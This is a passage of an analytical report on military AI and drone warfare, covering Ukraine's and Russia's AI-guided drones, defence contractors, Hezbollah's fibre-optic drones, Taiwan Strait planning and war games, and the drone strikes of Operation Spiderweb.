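If Russian crews cover their trucks with a new kind of net and guided drones stop recognising them, developers have to retrain the drones' software on new footage. Video from Ukrainian drones goes into Delta, the battlefield-management software, which takes in tens of terabytes of data a day. Ministry staff, volunteers and private companies label the trucks according to common rules. A drone maker then asks for footage shot from a similar height and with a similar camera to its own drone's, and retrains a small model on it. Breaking Defense reports that the training is done on government computers and that only the finished software leaves them, in encrypted form, so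 that Russia cannot easily copy it from a captured drone.

Ukraine has a great deal of combat footage for training these systems. The then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that drone video had confirmed 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026). That averages more than 2,200 a day. The ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which focuses on aerial targets. In September 2026 Ukraine agreed to let up to 12 British defence companies train models on Avengers Labs without taking the data away, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026).

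The ministry says that Avengers Labs finds 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The 70 percent is hard to judge because the ministry does not give a false alarm rate, and a program could find most of the equipment by also marking many other objects.

Ukraine also removed steps between the soldier and the supplier. Combat units choose drones themselves on a state marketplace called DOT-Chain Defence and pay from budgets the government allots them, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). The procurement agency handles contracts, payment and transport. Drones in stock arrive in nine days, according to Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). If a module stops working against new Russian jammers, units can quickly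 stop ordering it. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (November 2024) reports that engineers worked in repair vans and workshops close to the front, where they could see when their products failed. It also reports that the government had chosen not to regulate military AI.

According to CSIS, Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon to retrain, after which its engineers update every station remotely. Industry executives told CSIS that Russian forces once needed a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation, but by late 2024 sometimes needed only two or three days. If drone guidance takes about as long to retrain as Zvook, Ukraine could sometimes spend longer on an update than Russia needs to counter it.

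### Russia's route and its foreign chips

Russia set its priorities from the top down. A presidential decree of May 2024 named unmanned systems, autonomous vehicles and AI as critical technologies. State plans call for 130,000 large drones a year and a million drone specialists by 2030. In February 2026 Vladimir Putin created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. These plans show what the government intends, but they are weak evidence of what Russian units have now.

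Most of the successful weapons began outside state programmes. Bondar describes a pattern in which civilian engineers and volunteers build a drone in a garage, soldiers try it in combat, and the state then pays to standardise and mass-produce the designs that worked. Her example is the Molniya, a simple winged drone. Once it had proved effective, Russia adapted it for attack, reconnaissance and carrying supplies, and Molloy reports that some Molniyas now release a smaller FPV drone near the target. Private drone schools help new designs spread by adding them to courses faster than the army's training centres do and by passing operators' complaints back to engineers.

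Kronshtadt, which depended on state contracts and did not test its drone swarms in combat, struggled to develop them. In 2021 it promoted the Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones. In 2023 it took on a partner to write swarm software, and in 2024 the Grom was still in development. Ukrainian specialists who examined the company's Orion drones found no advanced onboard computer like those AI image processing usually needs. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Bondar found no evidence that its swarms had reached the front.

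Ukraine and Russia both got much of their technology from civilians, but they scaled it up differently. Ukraine lets hundreds of firms compete for orders from individual units. This favours quick changes, but it leaves the army with what Bondar's interviewees called a "zoo" of technologies, in which one soldier may have ten different programs on a phone or tablet. Russia picks fewer designs and builds them in large numbers. This worked well for fibre-optic drones, which needed mass production more than constant retraining.

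Russia's AI drones depend on imported electronics. Bondar analysed 705 AI-relevant components from drones that Ukraine had recovered. Companies headquartered in the United States accounted for 69 percent of the memory hardware, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese firms supplied less than 9 percent of all the components. The count is by headquarters, so it does not show which factory made a chip or who sold it to Russia. Most of the components were ordinary commercial parts, which smugglers can buy from dealers who supply makers of cameras or industrial robots. This helps explain why sanctions have not stopped them.

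Ukraine and Russia use some of the same hardware. The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone in Ukrainian service, carries Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer, which Ukrainian technicians also found in Russia's V2U drone. Unlike Russia, Ukraine can buy such parts openly.

### Companies as participants

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022, less than four months after the invasion. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that the company then placed a small team there to adapt its software to front-line needs. By early 2024, according to a Time report that The Insider cites, the Ukrainian military was using Palantir's technology to analyse intelligence and plan operations. The software combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. Commanders had sometimes waited hours or days for that information because the original systems could not share it. Neither Palantir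 nor Ukraine has said how many attacks the software has influenced.

Palantir gains knowledge from this, among other things. After meeting Karp in May 2026, Fedorov said that partners could train their models on "real data from a modern war", while Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner. The arrangement suits both, but it also lets a private company use what it learned in Ukraine to build products for other armies.

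Perennial Autonomy, founded by Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet and the Merops interceptor, and developed the Hornet's guidance software itself. Older reports call the company Project Eagle or Swift Beat. In July 2026 it launched a Hornet during a US Marine Corps exercise in California, while Ukraine was using the same weapon in large numbers. Thousands of launches against Russian jamming let a manufacturer both test its weapon and promote it.

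These firms have more influence over a war than a traditional arms supplier because their products need constant updates. An army can fire shells it has bought whether or not the maker approves. But guidance software loses value within weeks if nobody retrains it, and a cloud provider can cut off services, as Microsoft did to one Israeli unit in 2025. Ukraine limits this dependence by keeping its footage on its own computers and using many domestic suppliers.

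### Armed groups

Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon, has copied fibre-optic drone control, the best-known alternative to AI guidance. It resumed its war with Israel on 2 March 2026 and released its first video of a fibre-optic drone hitting an Israeli tank later that month, according to Defense News' *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026). A military expert close to the group put the cost at $300 to $400 per drone.

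Israeli defence officials said that Hezbollah's drone unit in southern Lebanon had 100 trained operators. By about the start of May, it had launched 160 drones at Israeli forces, 90 of them fibre-optic, according to Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026). By Molloy's figures, Ukraine uses more drones than that in an hour. Hezbollah's attacks still killed soldiers and led Israel to move several Iron Dome air-defence batteries to the border.

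A person steers these Hezbollah drones until impact. An Israeli military source told CNN that they were "a low-tech system adapted for asymmetric warfare" (Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann, 2026, *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection*). There is no confirmed case of Hezbollah using a drone that selected its own target. Analysts told Defense News that drone methods first seen in Ukraine were also appearing in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, and that Latin American drug cartels were using drones. They were describing drones in general and gave no evidence of AI guidance. The Houthis in Yemen have launched long-range drones for years, but a drone that flies to preset coordinates is autonomous only in navigation.

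Accounts differ on where Hezbollah got its drones. The expert close to the group says it builds them locally with 3D printers and civilian electronics, while Israel believes it imports civilian drones from China or Iran and adds explosives. Samuel Bendett of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, thinks Russian know-how may have reached Hezbollah through Iran. The group could also have learned a lot from the thousands of combat videos online.

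Hezbollah may have gone without AI guidance as much from lack of need as from lack of skill. Controlling a drone by cable already defeats jamming, and the cable can reach 15 kilometres or more, which is enough when Israeli troops are close by. AI guidance would become more attractive if Hezbollah ran short of good pilots or wanted to hit moving targets farther away. The vision software is free and small computers are easy to buy, so an armed group could probably assemble a crude version. Making it reliable would be harder without anything like Ukraine's store of labelled footage.

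### How the pace compares

| Actor and system | First reported use | First large purchase or deployment | Latest figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, AI-guided drones | Autumn 2023, in trials | About 10,000 drones, purchases beginning in 2024 | More than 70 AI-based systems in use in 2026 | Breaking Defense (2023), CSIS (2024), Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) |
| Russia, AI-guided drones | Mid to late 2023, on the Lancet-3 | No firm date; Ukraine recovered V2Us from mid-2025 | No published count | Institute for the Study of War, Bondar |
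| Israel, target-recommendation software | 2021 war in Gaza | October 2023 | As many as 37,000 people marked at the peak | A former chief of staff; officers whom Abraham interviewed |
| Palantir, data analysis for Ukraine | Early 2024 | No published figure | No published figure | The Insider, citing Time |
| Perennial Autonomy, Hornet | No firm date | More than 10,000 in three months of 2026 | The same | Rozouvan |
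| Hezbollah, piloted fibre-optic drones | March 2026 | 90 launched by about early May 2026 | The same | Defense News, Long War Journal |

On these dates, Ukraine took about two and a half years to go from trials of AI guidance to heavy use, with a clear setback in the first winter. Hezbollah's newspaper says the group modified its drones during the 15 months after the ceasefire of November 2024. Hezbollah was quicker partly because the technology was simpler and others had already solved the main problems.

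These systems may have been in use long before anyone reported it. Israel's 2021 date is public because a retired general chose to mention it, and Ukraine may have been using Palantir's software well before Time wrote about it.

### What slows adoption

Ukraine has more footage than it can easily use. Developers told Euromaidan Press that its quality varies and that finding, sorting and labelling the useful parts can be among the most expensive and time-consuming work in AI development. A model trained on summer fields may fail when snow covers them. Bondar says conditions differ so much along the front that developers often train separate models for particular sectors and types of drone.

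The computer and camera also limit what a drone can do. A more capable model needs more computing power, which adds weight and drains the battery, so the drone carries less explosive or has a shorter range. Many developers use the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. A better camera would often help more, because software cannot reliably recognise a tank that covers only a few pixels. But good thermal cameras are expensive, and the drone destroys its camera on impact.

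Operators learn the autonomous functions quickly, but engineers have to make the software work with each drone's flight controls, sensors and radio. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching terrain to stored images, called the neural network one piece among 35 others that must also work. CSIS reported in 2024 that Ukraine lacked computing infrastructure and had lost skilled workers who fled the war, though some kept working for their employers from abroad.

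Soldiers also have to trust the software. It wastes a drone if it misses a tank, and it could kill Ukrainian troops if it mistakes their vehicle for a Russian one. Because Ukrainian units choose much of their equipment, a brigade that distrusts AI can buy fibre-optic drones instead. That freedom slows adoption, but it also protects soldiers from a ministry that wants AI on every drone before the software is ready.

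Supply disruptions could suddenly slow both the Ukrainian and Russian armies. Ukraine produced 96 percent of the drones its forces used in 2024, by CSIS's count, but drones assembled there can still contain foreign parts, and China has banned sales of important drone components to Ukraine. Ukrainian firms have responded with domestic substitutes, including the "Shmavik", a replacement for the Chinese Mavic quadcopter. Russia has the same problem with American processors. It can switch to another chip if sanctions begin to work, but its engineers would have to adapt their software and test it again at the front.

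## What budgets, military writings, exercises and war games show about the Taiwan Strait

The evidence from the Taiwan Strait shows what China, Taiwan and the United States intend and expect, but not how well their weapons would perform. Both sides are planning for more autonomy than the war in Ukraine has required, mainly because an invasion fleet would have to cross about 170 kilometres of sea under heavy jamming.

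### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders use "intelligentized" warfare to mean warfare in which AI helps armed forces find and attack targets, command units and move supplies. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*, a June 2026 report from the Institute for the Study of War, says Xi Jinping made it a major priority for the PLA in 2020. The PLA's main strategy text of that year called it a "new military revolution". RAND (2026) finds that the PLA is focused on putting AI into kill chains.

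Swarms are central to these plans. Since at least 2020 the PLA has discussed how one command post could coordinate dozens of drones, and in 2021 it identified swarms as an area where it might overtake the United States. In March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas, which it said could launch 48 drones from one vehicle and coordinate 96 from one command post. Chinese sources say the Jiutian, a large drone that carries smaller ones, can coordinate 100. China has also converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones. The institute expects the PLA to use drones in these numbers to exhaust air defences in Taiwan or at US bases, so that more of its missiles get through.

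Footage of a launch shows that the drones fly, but not whether they divide tasks among themselves, as a swarm would, or follow preprogrammed routes. A converted J-6 needs little more than an autopilot to fly.

In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had named DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download. The tenders show that units wanted the software, but not that they received it or found it useful.

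The PLA's National University of Defense Technology tested an AI aide for battalion commanders in a simulated amphibious assault, against five officers with an average of 12 years' service. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says the aide made decisions 43 percent faster and was more than 90 percent accurate under jamming. The accuracy figure measures how well the software recalled important data, not how often its advice was right. The aide's developers ran the test themselves, and five officers are a small group. The developers acknowledge that the aide lacks a baseline for new commanders with no record of past decisions. According to the Ukrainian outlet Focus, nobody has tested it in cities or mountains, which make up much of Taiwan.

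### What the PLA says it learned from Ukraine

Chinese officers follow the war in Ukraine closely. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls their study of it the most systematic by any outside power, but limited because China is not fighting. In August 2026 the Institute for the Study of War reviewed a series of articles in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. The writers concluded that battlefield data now leads to new designs very quickly, so the PLA must buy equipment faster. They called cheap unmanned systems the "spear" of modern conflict and urged commanders to find new uses for old weapons.

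They also expected this kind of war to be temporary. One article predicted that attrition would give way to "dissipative warfare", in which an army attacks the connections that let enemy units fight together instead of destroying them one by one. Another, from March, acknowledged that jamming had limited drones in Ukraine and predicted that AI would overcome this by letting them operate in swarms.

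The institute's June report argues that the PLA tends to find support for programmes it has already chosen. PLA Daily praised Rubikon, a Russian drone organisation, for connecting front-line units with weapons developers, but left out its use of cheap, expendable drones. Another commentary said that unmanned warfare does not necessarily cost less, citing multi-million-dollar American drones. Officers have reason not to question official priorities, because Xi has removed more than 100 senior officials since 2022 and China's top military body has shrunk from seven members to two.

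The institute relied on official media and a selection of journals, and acknowledges that its review was not comprehensive. The PLA's private conclusions may also differ from what it tells its officers in a newspaper. And the August article about the "spear" suggests that at least some writers do appreciate cheap drones.

Geography is a better reason than inertia for the PLA to prefer large drones. Chinese troops could not use short-range FPV drones against Taiwan until they had landed or come close to the beach. Until then they would need drones that can cross the strait or take off from ships. Chinese journals have proposed ship-launched swarms to support a landing and uncrewed boats to clear mines ahead of it, and the navy began sea trials of a large ship with a catapult for drones in November 2025. The institute accepts that China's approach could prove better. It would regard FPV companies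 in ordinary brigades and large-scale training of drone pilots as signs that the PLA had changed its mind.

### The BladeAI video

In September 2026, BladeAI, a start-up in Shaanxi province, posted a promotional video in which its software plans a 48-hour air and naval blockade of Taiwan. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations found the video and gave it to The Telegraph, which published the story on 1 December (黃, 2026, *電訊報：中國AI模擬封台 首攻雷達飛彈*).

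The software works through nine phases. It sets the mission's goals, chooses aircraft and missiles, and reviews Taiwan's defences and the weather. It then ranks targets, with an early-warning radar in the mountains first, Taiwan's nine Patriot PAC-3 missile batteries second, and the air bases at Chiayi and Hualien third and fourth. For each target it proposes a combination of reconnaissance, jamming and strikes. Finally, it offers conservative, aggressive and balanced plans and recommends the balanced one. According to NDTV Profit's *48 Hours To Capture Taiwan?*, the software projects that this plan would destroy 80 percent of the Patriot batteries and crater both runways. Although the headline refers to capturing Taiwan, the plan in the video is for a blockade.

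A commander could use software like this for decision support, much as Israeli officers used Gospel. But a short promotional clip cannot show whether the software calculated the plan or someone scripted it. The four priorities are also large, well-known installations that an analyst could list without AI. Software would help more with tracking which radars were working and which batteries had moved.

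Weber pointed out that the simulation leaves out cyberattacks and possible intervention by the United States and Japan. Antena 3 adds that it gives little attention to China's navy or Taiwan's east coast. Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks the narrow scope may suit teaching. BladeAI had advertised that it had sold its target-identification module to a PLA academy, but later removed the claim from its website. The video is therefore good evidence of what a Chinese company thought the PLA would buy, but weak evidence of the PLA's actual war plan.

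The omissions would be dangerous if commanders relied on such a tool, because a simulation without American forces will make success look more likely. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that Chinese officials create a similar problem when they filter intelligence to match what their leaders expect. Software that used those reports could produce percentages that look precise but are too optimistic.

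According to another Chinese simulation, it would take about a thousand drones with jammers to suppress Starlink, the American satellite internet service, over Taiwan. The OECD's *China Simulates AI-Enabled Drone Swarm to Jam Starlink in Taiwan Conflict Scenario* (2025) calls the drones AI-enabled in its title, but its text only infers that they probably used AI.

### Hellscape, from open water to the beach

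Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke in June 2024 of turning the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to gain time for other forces. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) give the fullest public version of the idea in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. They think the plan suits Taiwan better than the United States, because American forces would have to attack from farther away with more expensive drones.

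In their version, Taiwan's units hide during the opening missile bombardment instead of trying to stop it, then attack when the invasion fleet sails. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the about 156,000 Allied troops who landed in Normandy on the first day in 1944. The same ships would have to cross many times, so losing one early would also remove its later trips. Even without sinking a ship, Taiwan could keep it out of action for days by damaging its radar or electronics.

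| Layer | Distance from shore | Main weapons | How the weapon gets its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones, cruise missiles | Onboard sensors search an area that people have chosen |
| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, medium-range attack drones, loitering anti-aircraft missiles | Mines and loitering missiles react to what comes near; drones attack landing craft slowed by the mines |
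| Final run | Last 5 km | FPV drones, small bombers, short-range missiles and rockets | Operators see the landing craft; software can finish a drone's attack |
| Beach | On shore | FPV drones, armed ground robots, anti-tank missiles, mines | Mostly operators nearby |

Pettyjohn and Campbell do not expect Taiwan to have working long-range communications in the outer layer of Hellscape. Commanders would know roughly where the fleet was and where it was heading but could not track individual ships, so they would send weapons that attack any ship they encounter. Drone boats would use cameras and radar to find targets inside a set area. An underwater drone could let several ships pass before attacking, to improve its chances of hitting a valuable one. The outer layer therefore depends on weapons that are autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because they search an area for ships and attack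 without further human approval.

One estimate is that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones would hit two or three and the missiles seven, which is one ship for every 33 to 50 drones and one for every seven missiles. The drones help mainly by making Chinese ships use up their interceptors. China has more than 140 major warships. Damaging 140 at the same rate would take 14 raids, with 1,400 drones and 700 missiles, and Taiwan's missile stocks are limited. The estimate comes from calculation, not tests, but it suggests that cheap drones could not replace missiles at this distance.

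In the middle layer, large Chinese ships would stop and release landing craft, which have much weaker defences. Drones would lay mines and replace any the PLA cleared, while salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones struck the slow-moving craft. Taiwan would have to develop some of this equipment first. Its current mines weigh 600 to 1,000 kilograms, too much for most drones to carry, so Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend a new mine of 50 to 100 kilograms.

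Closer to shore, the plan looks more like the fighting in Ukraine. It assumes that landing craft would come in waves of about 20 and take about ten minutes to cover the last five kilometres. If each craft took three drone hits to stop, operators would need 60 hits before the wave landed. That would require about 80 drones with terminal guidance, at a 75 percent hit rate, or 400 without it, at 15 percent. Craft that reached the beach would have to stand still to unload, and wrecks would block some of those behind them.

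All of this assumes that enough crews and weapons survive the bombardment. In *See the Drone 'Hellscape' That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, Ian Easton of the US Naval War College warns that a surprise attack could disable critical units and leave Taiwan with small raids instead of decisive swarms.

### What Taiwan and the United States have bought

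In August 2026 Taiwan approved a six-year, $7 billion special budget for drones. Its military wants more than 200,000 aerial drones and 1,300 drone boats. Even if the whole budget went to the aerial drones, it would average $35,000 each, which is enough for small drones but probably too little for a large share of them to be long-range.

Production is a bigger obstacle. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that Taiwanese factories make 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, so making 200,000 would take at least 20 years. The government wants to reach 180,000 a year by 2028. At that rate, 200,000 would take just over a year, but 180,000 is still fewer than Ukraine uses in a month. Politics has also caused delays. The Institute for the Study of War reported that the special defence budget Taiwan's legislature passed in May left out domestically made systems.

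At least two of Taiwan's marine battalions have given up heavy armour to become drone units, but defence minister Wellington Koo said that some new drone units would have to wait for funding before they received drones. The coast guard is developing a drone swarm but has so far tested it only in simulation, with 20 drones. Pettyjohn told the Wall Street Journal that buying drones was "the easy part" and that training would be harder. She and Campbell found that Taiwan's public plans still use drones mainly for reconnaissance and short-range attacks, with no discussion of drone boats or interceptors.

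The United States began its own effort, Replicator, in August 2023 to give American forces thousands of expendable uncrewed systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, and the Pentagon transferred the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In 2026 the Pentagon also created "Autowarcom" to expand its AI and drone capabilities, The Korea Times reported. The US military has also deployed LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed. Washington kept pursuing the idea after missing its first target, but these programmes don't show how many drones could reach Taiwan in time for a war.

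### Why both sides want more autonomy than Ukraine needed

In Ukraine a pilot can usually choose a target before the software takes over, but that is much harder 80 kilometres out to sea. An observer at sea level can see a ship only within about five kilometres, and Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to attack satellites and communications at the start of a war. Fibre-optic cable could help near the beach but is too short for the outer layer.

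China has the same problem in the other direction, because its drones would have to cross the strait and then operate through jamming over Taiwan. Their software would also have a harder time recognising targets than Taiwan's would. A ship on open water stands out from its background, although the PLA could confuse sensors with decoys and false heat sources. Taiwan's defenders would hide in cities and forests, and a pickup truck with rockets in the back looks like any other pickup. Autonomous drones sent to attack such trucks would put far more civilians at risk than drones sent to attack landing ships.

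Taiwan could not count on having time to retrain its software during the fighting, as Ukraine has done, because a landing could succeed or fail within days. The software would have to work the first time, even though nobody has footage of Chinese landing craft under drone attack to train it on.

Supply would also differ. Ukraine receives weapons and parts overland from its neighbours, while Taiwan might have to fight with what was on the island when a blockade began. Taiwan is trying to build drones without Chinese parts, which makes them more expensive. According to the Institute for the Study of War, China has also been limiting or delaying shipments of germanium, which is used in thermal imaging, and there have been similar problems with permanent magnets.

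Some lessons from Ukraine apply to the Taiwan Strait. Ukraine has sunk large Russian warships with drone boats, and its simple lock-on software would be useful against landing craft. But Ukrainian crews steered their boats over satellite links, and Taiwan would need boats that could attack without those links.

### War games in which machines had authority to act

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, uses a war game to explore what happens when armed forces let machines make some decisions. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and chose how much autonomy to allow them. Some players changed these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side crosses a threshold without expecting the other side to see it as one.

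The study's explanation is that deterrence used to require people to understand other people. With autonomous systems, people also have to understand machines, and machines have to interpret both people and other machines. The authors think machines would probably be worse at recognising signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A commander may turn a ship away to give the opponent a way out, but software that only checks whether the ship is still inside an attack zone would not recognise this.

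The game is best read as a demonstration that such escalation can happen, and how. One game cannot show how likely it is, because the result depends on the scenario, the players and the rules that the designers wrote for the machines. A different group might have kept its systems under tighter control. Wong and colleagues recommended war games with additional scenarios.

A later game at Stanford's Hoover Institution dealt directly with Taiwan. A journalist who took part describes it in Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). He played a senior Chinese general whose side had tried to be cautious. An AI-enabled system then malfunctioned and fired on a US vessel, killing American soldiers. In the game, American politicians called for retaliation, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the president came close to declaring an alliance. The malfunction was scripted, so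 the game provides no evidence of how often such systems fail. It was better suited to studying what people do after an accident, when they must decide whether the other side will believe it was one.

The numbers designers choose can also affect a game's results. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They had to supply rules and combat statistics for vehicles that did not yet exist. If designers set a machine's chance of hitting a target too high, players will learn to trust it too much. Researchers have since run crisis games with language models instead of people, which raises other problems.

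### Whether drones would deter a war or make a crisis less stable

The case for deterrence is that Beijing will not invade if it expects the landing to fail. Cheap drones could make failure more likely without requiring Taiwan to match China's navy. They could also make a surprise attack less rewarding. The BladeAI software selected a radar, Patriot batteries and two air bases as targets because losing them would cripple Taiwan's defences. An attacker could not disable thousands of drones hidden in trucks and warehouses by striking so few targets.

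This can work only if Beijing believes the drones are a credible threat. Its defence ministry's spokesman said that American supporters of Hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell", and military media called the United States a paper tiger. Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, nevertheless found that many Chinese military experts take the idea seriously and have suggested countering it with shipborne lasers, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. He concludes that the Communist Party's leaders are worried by the idea but are probably not convinced that the programmes have succeeded. Taiwan's current production gives them good reason to doubt it.

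If an arsenal takes six years to build, Beijing could be tempted to attack before the arsenal is ready. Xi wants the PLA to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, although that is a readiness goal, not a decision to go to war. The PLA's shortage of landing craft and the purge of its commanders are reasons for Beijing to wait.

Some analysts fear that AI could cause instability before an invasion begins, through a "flash war" in which autonomous systems on both sides react to each other before people can stop them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes this fear but doubts that the balance of AI capabilities would change how states perceive the risk of escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that arguments about instability generally rest on strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty affects states. Fear of losing control could instead make leaders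 more careful.

The risk of hitting the wrong ship depends largely on when commanders switch the weapons on. A boat that attacks any ship in its area makes some military sense once an invasion fleet has arrived. In a tense week before a war, the same water could contain Chinese coast-guard vessels, fishing boats, freighters and an American destroyer. Taiwan could keep its drone boats ashore until the fleet sailed, but if it expected China to cut its communications first, it would have reason to launch them early or let local commanders decide. Switching them on could also signal resolve, as it did for the players in the RAND game, but it would risk an accident. The understanding that Joe Biden and Xi reached in late 2024, which Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* discusses, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and would not prevent such an accident.

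Sea mines present the same dilemma with much older technology. Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to decide early whether to mine the approaches to its beaches, because Chinese aircraft would hunt minelaying ships once a war began. But if Taiwan lays the mines during a crisis, a Chinese patrol ship could hit one before either government has decided to fight.

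## Drone strikes on Russia's nuclear forces

The dangers of a drone war over Taiwan are still hypothetical, but Ukraine has already used drones against the forces of a nuclear power. Since 2023 it has struck Russia's nuclear-capable bombers and missile-warning radars. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in response. AI's role in these attacks was smaller and is less certain than many accounts suggest.

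### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian airbases with small FPV drones launched from trucks parked nearby. The drones hit Belaya in Siberia (more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine), Olenya in the Arctic, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in western Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds a fifth target, Ukrainka in the Far East, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way to the base.

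Preparation took 18 months. In the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, its head, Vasyl Maliuk, says his agents set up a logistics company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and brought in 150 drones, which they hid in wooden cabins. Russian drivers took the cabins to the bases without knowing what they were carrying. The roofs then opened by remote control. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, 117 drones took off, each costing $600 to $1,000.

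Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including 34 percent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. Maliuk's service has described the same 41 aircraft both as hit and as destroyed, while other Ukrainian government sources said "at least 13" were destroyed, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*.

Independent counts are much lower. Janes matched drone videos to satellite images and found 12 aircraft destroyed: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport. It listed two more as damaged and eight as possibly damaged. Militarnyi's *Operation Spider's Web* (2025) counts 13 destroyed, and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counts 15, with up to 23 affected in total. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) reports that US officials put the number destroyed at "around 10".

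Some of the difference between Ukraine's figure and the independent ones may be damage that outsiders cannot see. Satellite images clearly show a burnt-out bomber but may not show a hole from a small charge, and a drone's video ends when the drone explodes, before it can show the damage. Janes lists two Tu-22M3s as only possibly damaged, although videos show drones landing on them. Still, even the highest independent figure is little more than half of Ukraine's.

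The losses were serious for Russia's bomber fleet but small relative to its whole nuclear arsenal. CSIS estimates that about 65 Russian bombers (52 Tu-95MS and 13 Tu-160) have a strategic nuclear mission, so the seven destroyed were about 11 percent of them. Bombers account for 586 of Russia's 2,832 strategic warheads, and land-based missiles and submarines carry most of the rest. If the bombers' warheads were spread evenly among the 65, the seven would have carried about 2 percent of Russia's strategic warheads.

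### What officials said about AI

The SBU describes the AI only briefly. Its annual report, Security Service of Ukraine's *2024* (2025), describes combining manual control with AI algorithms. It says some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a pre-planned route". According to the statement Janes quotes, the warhead then went off automatically on contact with a "specifically designated target". If so, people had chosen the targets in advance, and even a drone that finished its attack alone was not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

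Footage that Ukraine released supports part of this. It shows the controls of ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists, and Janes identified preset waypoints on the screen. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) explains that ArduPilot keeps a drone on its path when the pilot temporarily loses the signal. This could account for the SBU's description even if the drones had no image recognition. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the aircraft, and RBC-Ukraine reports that the operators received specific targets.

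Two other accounts go further. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, says that developers used old bombers in a Poltava museum to train AI to recognise the aircraft and strike where it would do most damage. CSIS's article on Russia's nuclear bombers says drones "independently located and struck targets" but gives no evidence. In CSIS's other article, Kateryna Bondar thinks the museum training is likely but writes that there is "no public confirmation" of autonomous AI strikes. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, also found no direct evidence that AI steered the drones' final approach.

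The SBU says elsewhere in its annual report that it is still working on drones that can track and strike targets by themselves after losing contact with the pilot. The SBU may have written that passage before June 2025, so the passage does not rule out that such drones were first used in Spiderweb.

Hitting the targets did not always require such software. A Tu-95 has a wingspan of about 50 metres, so a drone with working satellite navigation could hit one by flying to the right parking spot, if the bomber hadn't moved. Hitting a particular fuel tank would take a pilot or image-recognition software. The videos show drones reaching such weak points, but not whether a pilot or software steered them there.

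### Early-warning radars and later strikes

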